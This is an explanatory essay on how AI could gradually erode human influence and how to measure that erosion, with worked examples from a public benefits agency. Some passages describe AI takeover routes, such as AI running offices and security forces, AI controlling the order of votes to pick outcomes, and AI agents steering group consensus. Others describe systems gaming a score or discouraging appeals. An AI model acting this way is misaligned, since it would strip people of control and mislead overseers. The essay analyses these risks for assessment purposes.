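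Property rights are also only as secure as the government that enforces them. A worker who loses her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments has no other income if those stop.

Ownership often brings little influence even when it is secure. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) points out that people who invest through funds typically leave the voting to asset managers, often with minimal input. Workers have a different kind of power, because an employer who needs them loses money when they strike. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI that replaces labour will reduce society's incentive to care about people and entrench those who already hold power. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) A generous dividend could make up for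 workers' lost wages and still leave them without the leverage they had from being able to strike.

### Elections, law and force

A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. A large majority that wanted to restrict AI or tax its owners could elect a government to do so, and courts could enforce the laws. This is probably the best reason to doubt the argument, at least in established democracies.

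Kulveit and colleagues reply that formal controls depend partly on people being needed. A government that wants to ignore an election needs officials and soldiers to cooperate, and some may refuse. If AI ran the offices and the security forces, fewer people would be able to refuse. Legislators might also rely on AI to draft laws and explain existing ones, until they had little independent basis for rejecting its advice.

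Formal authority can outlast real power. British bills still need the monarch's assent to become law, but no monarch has refused it since 1708. Sceptics answer that kings resisted losing power, as Charles I did when he fought a civil war against Parliament, which executed him in 1649. Voters who were losing control might also notice and resist, if they still had a way to do so.

AI could also strengthen democratic control. In a survey by the Collective Intelligence Project, 65.8% of respondents said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even assuming it decides more accurately than humans. But 77.2% said they would be more inclined to take part in a local decision if an AI report explained what it would mean for their household. This is a stated intention, and fewer people may actually take part, because attending a meeting takes more effort than saying yes to a survey.

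People might also use collective decisions to control AI itself. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) applies social choice theory, the study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. It treats a deployed AI system as a rule for making such decisions, so researchers can check the system against the standards they already use for voting rules. The framework is a first step, and a company would still have to let the public decide, either voluntarily or because a law required it.

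### A culture that no longer needs people

Until now, cultures have depended on people to create ideas and pass them on. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a sceptical forum post, accepts that this has limited cultures, because a way of life that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves would tend to die out. If AI did the work, that limit would no longer apply. *Human Empowerment in an AI Society* compares ideas that evolve among AI systems to a virus that is adapted to another species and has no limit on the harm it does when it infects people.

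Culture shapes taste, so people's choices about what to watch and read are not a fully independent check on it. A child who grows up with AI-generated stories will learn to enjoy certain things in them and judge other stories partly by that. This weakens the objection that if AI makes engaging material cheap, a group with 1% of the money might produce work as appealing as its rivals', and audiences could then pick whatever suits them.

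### How losses spread, and whether AI can represent people

Money can buy political influence, which can then produce laws that bring in more money. The *Gradual Disempowerment Monthly Roundup* notes that the AI industry is already turning its economic interests into political ones. It adds that people are doing this for their own reasons, and that disempowerment should generally be expected to start this way.

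But domains can also support each other. Voters with real power could protect workers' incomes, and people with secure incomes have time for politics. Kulveit and colleagues therefore need a reason to expect the links to work against people, and the main one is competition. A firm or an army that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't, even if every competitor would prefer to keep people in charge. Whether that happens depends on how well governments can coordinate. A commenter on the forum version of *Gradual Disempowerment* finds it more plausible that power would concentrate in a few people than that humanity as a whole would lose it, though the difference might not matter much to most people.

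Some writers hope that AI could represent people directly. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature of millions of personal AIs. Each is trained on one citizen's needs and beliefs, debates and votes on her behalf, and consults her on the subjects she cares about most. Kulveit and colleagues also recommend developing AI delegates.

*Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* welcomes AI representatives for individuals but doubts that they are enough, because governments and companies will have them too and can pay for stronger ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces better lawyers, but they are human and she may still outwit them. A cheap AI model has less chance against an expensive one. A company's AIs can also share one strategy, which is harder for the AIs of a million citizens with different aims.

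Readers of the post replied that representatives with some shared values might coordinate much better than people do, and that a government could give every citizen an equally powerful representative and ban all others. The ban would work only if citizens already controlled the government, and the post concludes that people need a state committed to empowering them.

### Counting the groups that can decide

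Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose a way to measure collective influence for RAND, an American research organisation. They start with decisive coalitions, the groups whose members can settle a collective decision when they agree. A coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive without any one of its members. Moon and Boudreaux track three things:

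- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle decisions;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many members are human.

Suppose a town committee has five seats and decides by majority. Any three members can settle a decision, so there are ten minimal coalitions, one for each way to choose three members from five. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

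| Seats held by AI | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human coalitions. With two AI seats, the three humans can still decide anything, but only if they all agree. With three AI seats, the humans can neither pass a proposal nor block one that all the AI systems support.

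In this route, which Moon and Boudreaux call AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain decision-making power. The second route is human disenfranchisement, in which fewer people take part. If the town abolished two of the five seats because software now did their work, any two of the remaining three members could settle a decision. Every coalition would still be all human, so the loss would show up in the coalitions' size rather than their composition. The third route is agenda control, in which AI influences which alternatives reach the people who decide.

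Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes matters. If the committee with three AI seats required at least one human in every majority, its two human members could block any proposal by both voting against it, but they would still need an AI vote to pass one.

The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices. If that coalition has only one member, that member is a dictator, who could be a person or an AI. But the description also fits a jury that must be unanimous, where the only decisive coalition is the whole jury. An assessor therefore has to check who belongs to the coalition before treating the end state as a loss.

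In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might be unable to reverse such a loss. The AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. Each seems plausible, but the coalition counts alone don't show that any of them holds. Moon and Boudreaux suggest testing separately whether an organisation could restore human decision-making.

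### Voting power

The American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised a different measure in 1965. A member's Banzhaf score is the share of all possible combinations of the other members' votes in which her vote changes the result. With n members, this is:

Number of combinations in which her vote is decisive ÷ 2<sup>n−1</sup>

On the five-seat committee, a member's vote is decisive when the other four split two against two. This happens in six of the 16 ways those four can vote, so her score is 37.5%.

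The measure can reveal votes that have no effect. Banzhaf showed that three of the six members of a county board in New York together held 5 of the board's 30 votes but could never change a result, because any two of the other three members together had a majority.

If two of the five committee seats go to AI systems that vote independently, every member still scores 37.5%, and the humans hold 60% of the total voting power. The coalition count looks more alarming because it measures whether humans can decide without AI, and only one of the ten three-member coalitions is all human. Both results are correct, and an assessor interested in both questions should report both.

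AI systems that are copies of the same model may not vote independently. If the two systems always vote alike, they act as one member with two votes. That member's vote is decisive in six of the eight ways the three humans can vote, a score of 75%, while each human's score falls to 25%. The AI systems would then have half the total voting power with 40% of the seats. If AI held three of the five seats and voted as a bloc, the humans would have no voting power.

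### When people approve whatever AI proposes

Suppose all five members are human, but an AI system writes every proposal and the members approve them all. The ten minimal coalitions still contain only humans, and each member's Banzhaf score is still 37.5%. Both measures depend on who has the power to decide, so neither changes if people stop using that power.

AI can also determine the result when the members think carefully about every vote. In this example, the committee has money for a clinic, a bus route or a library:

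- Two members prefer the clinic, then the bus, then the library.
- Two prefer the bus, then the library, then the clinic.
- One prefers the library, then the clinic, then the bus.

Suppose five members of a group are choosing between a clinic, a bus and a library by voting on two options at a time. The clinic beats the bus by three votes to two, the bus beats the library by four to one, and the library beats the clinic by three to two. An AI system that chooses the order of the votes can make any of the three win. To get the clinic, it puts the bus against the library first, then the clinic against the winner. To get the library, it starts with the clinic against the bus. This assumes that members vote for the option they prefer each time. If one option beat both of the others, it would win in any order, but the system could still leave it out. An assessor therefore needs to record who can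 add options and set the order of votes.

AI agents can also influence groups through conversation. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), AI agents joined groups of people who could adopt one another's expressions over several rounds. Agents that kept using the same expressions pulled the group's consensus towards them, while a weaker, less consistent model had much less effect. People were more reluctant to adopt an expression they thought came from an AI, but more willing if it was close to what the group already used. Labelling AI contributions might therefore reduce this influence, though less so once other people have started repeating them.

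### Indicators for a whole society

Labour's share of national income is the simplest indicator of how much an economy relies on people. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 60% of GDP in the United States. A falling share doesn't necessarily make workers poorer. If an economy triples in size while labour's share falls from 60% to 30%, total pay still rises by half.

Labour's share of national income is only a rough guide to workers' leverage. The engineers who run an electricity grid earn a tiny part of national income, but a strike by them could stop almost all economic activity. A better indicator would be how much output would continue if workers stayed at home for a month. That is harder to estimate, though past strikes offer some evidence.

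Governments could also track the share of their revenue that comes from taxes on wages. A fall in this share would suggest that they depend less on working people, as rentier states do. But the share could also fall because a government taxed AI companies at voters' demand. Such a tax could protect people's incomes while weakening the government's financial reason to care whether they have jobs, so an assessor should record these two effects separately.

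The share of decisions made by AI depends on what counts as a decision. If a bank's software approves 99,000 card payments while its staff decide on 1,000 mortgages, AI makes 99% of the decisions, but perhaps not the ones that matter most to customers. Kulveit and colleagues suggest counting major corporate decisions, which helps if people can agree on which decisions are major. They also propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand it. But tax law was already hard to understand before chatbots, and AI may help people understand it.

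*Tracking AI Influence*, a public dashboard, gathers indicators of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems. It is meant to monitor gradual disempowerment, but AI can become more influential without people losing influence. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes combining several indicators of how much power different actors have to shape the AI ecosystem. The index could show whether a few companies were gaining control, which a measure of total AI use would miss.

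### What adoption figures leave out

Most of these indicators rise when people hand work to AI, whether or not they lose anything by it. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) cites research since 1954 showing that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some fields. For example, doctors at a hospital that relies on a better forecast may have more control over what happens to patients.

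Changes in people's jobs are just as ambiguous. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) describes MIT research on more than 20 firms where staff were shifting from doing the work to supervising it. A supervisor may direct far more work than she used to do herself, or she may approve work she doesn't understand.

RAND suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how broad the AI's authority is. A low override rate may mean that people have stopped checking or that the recommendations are good. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes distinguishing between the two by giving overseers some examples they ought to reject and seeing whether they do. It also suggests interviewing people who use AI in a particular job.

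Two councils with the same level of adoption could then get very different results, as in this invented example.

| Evidence | First council | Second council |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals drafted by AI | 90% | 90% |
| AI proposals approved unchanged | 95% | 95% |
| Deliberately flawed proposals rejected | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Time needed to resume work without AI | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| Spending plans after voters elect a party that promised more buses | More buses | No change |

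The first council has probably delegated the drafting and kept control. In the second, councillors approve almost anything and election results have stopped affecting policy. A single election is weak evidence because a council may break a promise for lack of money. An assessor would need to follow several elections.

Planted errors also have limits. A reader of the forum post pointed out that they tend to test for failures someone expected, and that they miss institutional reasons for poor oversight. A councillor may spot a flawed proposal and say nothing because she fears being held liable for the delay, or she may report it to a department that takes a year to respond.

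## How to assess a real AI deployment

Suppose a public benefits agency replaces its front-desk clerks with an AI system that answers questions, takes applications and books interviews. An assessor who wants to know whether this expands or erodes people's means has to make several choices before collecting data, and each can change the answer.

The national phone line of the US Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits, is a similar case. It now has an AI chatbot that answers 74 common questions. Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month in the fiscal year to September 2025, up from about 300,000 the year before, according to an audit of the line by the SSA Office of the Inspector General, *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

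### Whom to include

An agency's records mostly cover people it has served, so the assessor should also look for people who gave up, never applied or use other parts of the agency. About 25 million of the 94 million calls to SSA that year ended without any service, and SSA's waiting-time figures exclude those calls. In SSA's survey, which was open only to callers who had spoken to an employee, 87% said the first contact had resolved their problem.

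Some of the people affected may never use the new system. Starting in July 2025, SSA had about 1,000 local office employees answer the national line each day instead of serving visitors. The auditors did not check whether visitors waited longer. The agency later reported that waits at local offices had fallen by more than 30% since the 2024 fiscal year, according to *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026). But a shorter wait doesn't help someone whose office has closed. Wagner's *Dem senators demand answers on SSA field office closures despite Bisignano’s vow* (2026) reports that senators were questioning the agency about closures.

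### Compared with what?

Suppose the assessor measures an applicant's chance of getting a decision within 30 days. Last year, 1,250 people applied to the agency with the front desk, and its staff could decide 1,000 claims in time. This year, residents use their own AI assistants to prepare applications, and 2,000 people apply. With the AI front desk, the agency decides 1,400 claims in time, so each applicant has a 70% chance.

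| Baseline | Claims decided in time | Chance | Effect of the AI desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at the desk this year | 1,000 of 2,000 | 50% | Gain of 20 points |
| The year before | 1,000 of 1,250 | 80% | Loss of 10 points |
| An AI desk with clerks for difficult cases | 1,700 of 2,000 | 85% | Loss of 15 points |
| What people are owed: a decision within 30 days | 2,000 of 2,000 | 100% | Shortfall of 30 points |

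The agency can use the first baseline to decide whether to bring back the old desk, and residents can use the second to see whether they are better off than before. The third is most useful to an agency that will use AI regardless and is deciding how.

The no-AI baseline gets worse as other people adopt AI. If that raised applications to 4,000 and the agency could still decide only 1,400, an applicant's chance would fall to 35%. With clerks alone, it would be 25%, so the AI desk would show a gain of 10 points even though applicants would have less than half the chance they had last year. An assessor should therefore distinguish between no AI at this agency and no AI anywhere, because the agency could choose only the first.

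*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases in which officials or reputable sources linked a surge in demand for a government service to AI. Some German social courts, for example, largely blame AI-generated claims for a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025. These cases can't show how much of any surge AI caused. Governments can respond quickly with fees or in-person requirements, but these also make services harder to reach for people who don't use AI.

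A surge in applications can be good for residents. If all 2,000 applicants were already entitled to benefits last year, but 750 of them didn't apply because the forms were too hard, then only half of those entitled got a timely decision that year. With the AI desk, that share would be 20 points higher. If the extra 750 applications are duplicates, the loss in the table is closer to the truth.

Of these baselines, only what people are owed doesn't fall when services get worse. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) discuss a Missouri court case about food benefits in *Due Process on Hold*. Nearly half of the state's refusals were for procedural reasons, such as a missed interview, and some applicants had called ten to twenty times without getting through. The judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to a fair procedure. But the law set no standard for how easy it should be to get an interview,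 so an assessor may have to turn a general right into a number. A shortfall against this baseline also doesn't show that AI is to blame. Missouri's call centre, for example, was badly understaffed.

A measured improvement can depend heavily on which earlier date is used for comparison. The Social Security Administration (2025) announced that callers' average wait fell from 30 minutes in January 2025 to 7 minutes in September, a drop of 77%. Compared with the 12 minutes of September 2024, the drop was 42%. January was the year's peak, and the agency attributes the high number of calls early that year to a new law that affected 3.2 million people. Waits would probably have fallen somewhat anyway once that surge passed.

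### How long to study it, and what to record

The study should run for at least a year, because people on food benefits must renew them every 6 to 12 months. Early results can also mislead. Nava, which builds software for public services, piloted a chatbot for benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles for 14 weeks, and caseworkers tended to use it less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*. The assessor should add a withdrawal test and ask how long the agency would need to hire and train new clerks.

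The assessor should record how much money people receive, how many hours they spend getting it, how reliably they can get each kind of request done, and whether they can reach a person, appeal a decision and keep their affairs private. The assessor should also report results separately for residents who read poorly or have no phone.

Even a simple quantity like waiting time needs a careful definition. SSA's 7-minute average for September 2025 counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as having waited zero minutes. Callers who stayed on the line waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about 62. The auditors were right that the published figures were accurate, and Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) was also right to emphasise that the average hid longer waits.

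### Separating the effect of AI from everything else

SSA's average wait fell from 13.3 minutes in June 2025 to 7.5 in July, the month the extra staff joined the phone line. The auditors credit both the new phone platform and the staff changes for the year's improvement, but their figures don't show how much each contributed, let alone how much the chatbot did. An assessor who can plan ahead can use better methods.

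| Method | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random access for individuals | Effects on the people who use the system | Effects on others in the same queue |
| Staggered roll-out | Effects on a whole office or town | Effects that reach every office at once |
| Randomly assigned goals | The chance of attaining goals that few people currently have | How hard people try when the need is real |
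| Audits of whether an option works | Options that exist only on paper | Problems that the auditors don't have themselves |
| Survey questions on agency | Pressure, and decisions people didn't want to hand over | Losses people haven't noticed or have got used to |

Randomly assigning access to an AI system is the most direct way to find out what effects the system has. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (2026) covers 2,050 refugee cases in Switzerland, split equally between two groups. Using AI to match refugees to places increased employment. This is strong evidence that AI expanded employment, an important means for pursuing one's aims, but it doesn't show whether refugees had more choice about where to live or what work to do.

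At the front desk, the agency could use a lottery to decide who gets the AI system and who sees a clerk. But the two groups would compete for a limited number of decisions. Suppose each group has 100 applicants and the agency can decide only 100 claims in time. If the AI group's claims arrive sooner, that group might get 60 decisions and the clerks' group 40. The trial would show an advantage of 20 percentage points for the AI group, even though the agency decided no more claims than it would have without the AI.

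A staggered roll-out avoids this problem by introducing AI to whole offices in random order. Suppose timely decisions rise from 60% to 72% at the first offices, and from 60% to 67% at offices still waiting for the system. The estimated effect is the difference between the two rises, 5 percentage points. SSA moved all 1,231 of its local offices to the new phone platform in one year, and a random order would have allowed this kind of comparison. The comparison works less well if residents can travel to another office, or if AI-written applications slow down every office in the country.

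### Giving people goals at random

Goal-attainment measures depend on how people would pursue goals they don't currently have. Researchers can assign goals at random and see who succeeds, rather than trying to predict this. For example, they could ask 400 volunteers to use a test version of the service, half with clerks and half with AI, and give each volunteer one of eight tasks, such as reporting a change of income or appealing a refusal. Each task would then have 25 attempts with clerks and 25 with AI, and the share that succeed in each group would estimate the probability of attaining that goal.

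If the true success rate is 50%, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points either way for a single task and about 7 for the average across all eight. Repeated attempts matter even more when the measure squares each probability to reward reliability. With one attempt per task, every estimate is 0 or 1, so squaring changes nothing and the researchers would record an average of 0.5 instead of the correct 0.25.

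*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design with 125 caseworkers who help people apply for food benefits and other programmes. Each answered 45 questions, drawn at random from a larger set, about hypothetical clients. Caseworkers without AI got 49% right. The others saw suggestions from a simulated chatbot whose accuracy the researchers had set in advance, and those with the most accurate versions (96% to 100%) scored 27 percentage points higher than caseworkers without AI.

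On questions that caseworkers without AI got right 38% of the time, a wrong chatbot suggestion lowered accuracy by 18 points. Caseworkers also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one, since their opinion of its accuracy barely correlated with its actual accuracy (0.04).

The experiment measured whether caseworkers gave correct answers, not whether clients received benefits, and caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. They also didn't have to write their own prompts. A volunteer with an assigned goal may give up sooner than someone who needs the money for food, or may stay calmer and make fewer mistakes.

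Tests of AI models alone are less useful to the assessor, because a resident could misunderstand a correct answer or be unable to act on it. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), for example, tests how well AI can help people navigate food benefits, and the best model scored 77% in October 2026. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI in deciding benefits cases and similarly concludes that evaluations need to reflect the setting where people will use the system.

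### Checking whether an option can really be used

If an agency tells residents they can always ask for a person, an auditor can test this by asking for one at different times of day and recording what happens. Daw and colleagues describe how US Senator Elizabeth Warren's office called the Social Security Administration every hour and found waits of 100 minutes, with only half of the calls reaching an employee. Such audits are especially useful when official records are poor. Bramwell (2026) reports in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* that a US Treasury inspector general found the IRS's data on its chatbots too unreliable to show whether they worked well.

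A known weakness of test calls is that the auditor's question is artificial, a problem the tax agency had when it used this method on its phone line. Auditors may also be more fluent and patient than the people who depend on the service. The assessor could reduce this bias by paying people who read poorly, or who have no phone, to attempt real tasks, and following each attempt until the person gets an answer or gives up.

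### Asking people about their own power

Surveys can cover things that records and test calls can't, such as whether people felt forced to use the AI desk. Poverty researchers have used survey questions about agency for decades. *Concepts and Measures of Agency* (Alkire, 2008) reviews these questions using Sen's definition of agency as the ability to act on what one values and has reason to value.

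The most common indicators are assets such as literacy, land or group membership, which are easy to record but may be poor measures of agency. In Alkire's example, two people own the same land and tools, but one loves farming, while the other would rather play the guitar in a city and stays because of ageing parents. A woman's power to make decisions can also change while her assets stay the same, for example if her husband starts to share decisions with her.

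Another approach is to ask people to place themselves on a ten-step ladder, from completely powerless to very powerful. The answers are hard to interpret because one person may be thinking of her husband and another of the government. Someone can also have a lot of power at home and none at the benefits office, so Alkire recommends separate questions for different parts of life.

Some surveys ask who usually makes certain decisions, such as those about a person's own health care, but someone may be happy to leave a decision to others. In *Measuring Empowerment in Practice*, a World Bank paper, Alsop and Heinsohn (2005) deal with this partly by separating whether a choice exists, whether people use it, and whether it brings the result they wanted. According to Alkire, they also suggest asking people who didn't make a decision whether they could have made it if they had wished.

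At the front desk, the assessor could ask residents whether they could have spoken to a person, whether they tried, and whether they succeeded. Suppose 90 out of 100 think they could have, 20 tried and 5 succeeded. Almost everyone seems to have had the option from the first answer, but 15 of the 20 who tried to use it failed. Alsop and Heinsohn advise defining such indicators locally, which makes the questions more relevant but the results harder to compare between places.

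Another set of questions measures autonomy by asking people to rate four reasons for doing something: someone or something forced them, they wanted to avoid guilt or disapproval, they think it is important, or it fits their wider view of how to live. A resident who uses the AI desk only because the counter has closed would rate the first reason highly. But people may come to value what they can't avoid. In a study in Kerala, India, most women deeply valued their household duties, and the researchers could not be sure how much this reflected a lack of alternatives.

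People's feelings about control can also differ from their views of the service. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) gave people in the United Kingdom descriptions of tax, welfare and bail decisions made with or without AI. Descriptions of efficient AI increased trust in government but reduced people's sense of control. An agency that asked only about trust would have missed that reduction. However, the participants were reacting to descriptions, not to services they had used. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (Goyal, 2025) found that people's preferences between AI and human caseworkers for food benefits often formed without clear evidence. Survey answers are therefore most useful alongside a test of what people can do.

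### One index or a table of results

The assessor may want to combine these results into a single index. An index is easy to publish and compare, but the choice of weights can decide the outcome. This invented example uses three measures and the same three front desks.

| Share of residents who can | Clerks only | AI only | AI with clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a decision within 30 days | 50% | 70% | 85% |
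| Reach a person within a day | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Get a mistake corrected | 40% | 45% | 50% |
| Average with equal weights | 57% | 55% | 72% |
| Average with double weight on decisions | 55% | 59% | 75% |

The AI-only desk scores slightly worse than the clerks with equal weights, but slightly better if timely decisions count double. *From Principles to Practice* (Bray, 2026) proposes giving measures of empowerment the same weight as measures of efficiency. That would stop an agency from ignoring empowerment, but giving the two groups equal weight is still a judgement, and so is deciding which measures belong in each.

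A partial ranking avoids weights by placing one option above another only if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. AI with clerks then ranks above both alternatives, but clerks only and AI only can't be ranked against each other. In this example, the agency doesn't need to compare those two, because a better option is available.

If a verdict requires all the measures to move the same way, each added measure makes a verdict less likely. If each measure were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, three would all move the same way a quarter of the time, and ten would do so about once in 500 times. Small random differences can also block a verdict, so the assessor should decide in advance how large a change has to be to count. Publishing the full table of measures, along with the weights that would reverse the result, is more informative than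 publishing only an index or a partial ranking. Counting each person's deprivations, as in the Alkire-Foster method, can show whether the losses fall on the same people.

The assessor should also fix the list of measures before the system launches. In the summer of 2025, the US Social Security Administration removed most phone measures from its website, including the average wait for a callback. USA Today (2025) counted 34 real-time measures the agency had stopped publishing. According to Nextgov, its commissioner told lawmakers that the change was meant to avoid discouraging people from calling. Whatever the reason, choosing which figures to publish after seeing the results can give a misleading picture even if the figures are accurate.

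### When the measure becomes a target

A measure can become less reliable once an organisation has a reason to improve the figure. SSA's strategic plan made a shorter average wait a goal. Suppose 100 callers each wait 20 minutes on hold. The agency then offers callbacks, and 60 callers accept and wait an hour each. Because those 60 waits count as zero, the reported average falls from 20 minutes to 8, while the true average rises to 44. Many callers may prefer a callback because they can do something else while they wait, but the reported average would fall whether or not they preferred it.

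A company with a contract to run the front desk could exploit other measures. If the agency paid it by the number of options, it could split one form into ten. If the agency paid it by the average success rate, it could add easy tasks. A service that succeeds at half of its 10 difficult tasks could add 90 trivial ones that always work, raising its average from 50% to 95% without helping any more people with difficult problems.

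The company could also steer people's aims. If the assessor picks test goals in proportion to residents' recent requests, an AI system that discouraged residents from appealing would face fewer appeals in the test and get a better score. The assessor can make this harder by drawing goals from records that predate the system, keeping the exact test tasks secret and giving difficult goals a fixed share of the test. But a list of old goals becomes outdated, and whoever updates it has to decide whether a change in requests reflects new needs or the system's influence.

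The problem is more serious when an AI system uses the measure to choose its own actions, because it may find flaws that nobody expected. Heitzig and Potham therefore propose soft maximisation, in which the system favours actions with higher scores but doesn't always pick the highest. If Q(a) is the score of action a in bits, the probability of choosing it is proportional to:

2<sup>βQ(a)</sup>

β determines how strongly the AI system favours high-scoring actions. If β is 1, the system is twice as likely to choose an action that scores one bit higher than another, and if β is 5, it is 32 times as likely. Heitzig and Potham argue that their measure will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and that fully maximising it could push those aspects to harmful extremes. A lower β reduces that risk, but the system more often passes up actions that would help people.

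Suppose the system can choose between a useful redesign that scores 2 bits and a padded menu that wrongly scores 3. A full maximiser would always choose the padded menu, while a soft maximiser with β = 1 would choose it two thirds of the time. This improvement depends on how many versions of each action the system considers. With ten versions of the padded menu and one useful redesign, the soft maximiser would choose a padded menu 95% of the time.

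A system using soft maximisation can also take a harmful action even when the measure correctly scores it as terrible. If the action scores 10 bits less than the only alternative and β is 1, the system has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing it. Over 1,000 such decisions, it would more likely than not do so at least once. For irreversible actions, such as deleting the only record of someone's claim, a firm prohibition is safer.

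Heitzig and Potham also mention using the measure to constrain a system that pursues some other aim, for example by requiring that people's long-term power never fall below its starting level. They warn that such a requirement may sometimes be impossible to meet. An agency could write a similar minimum into its contract with the company, based on randomly assigned tasks and applied separately to each group of residents. The company would gain nothing from inflating a score already above the minimum, but it would still be tempted to inflate one just below it.
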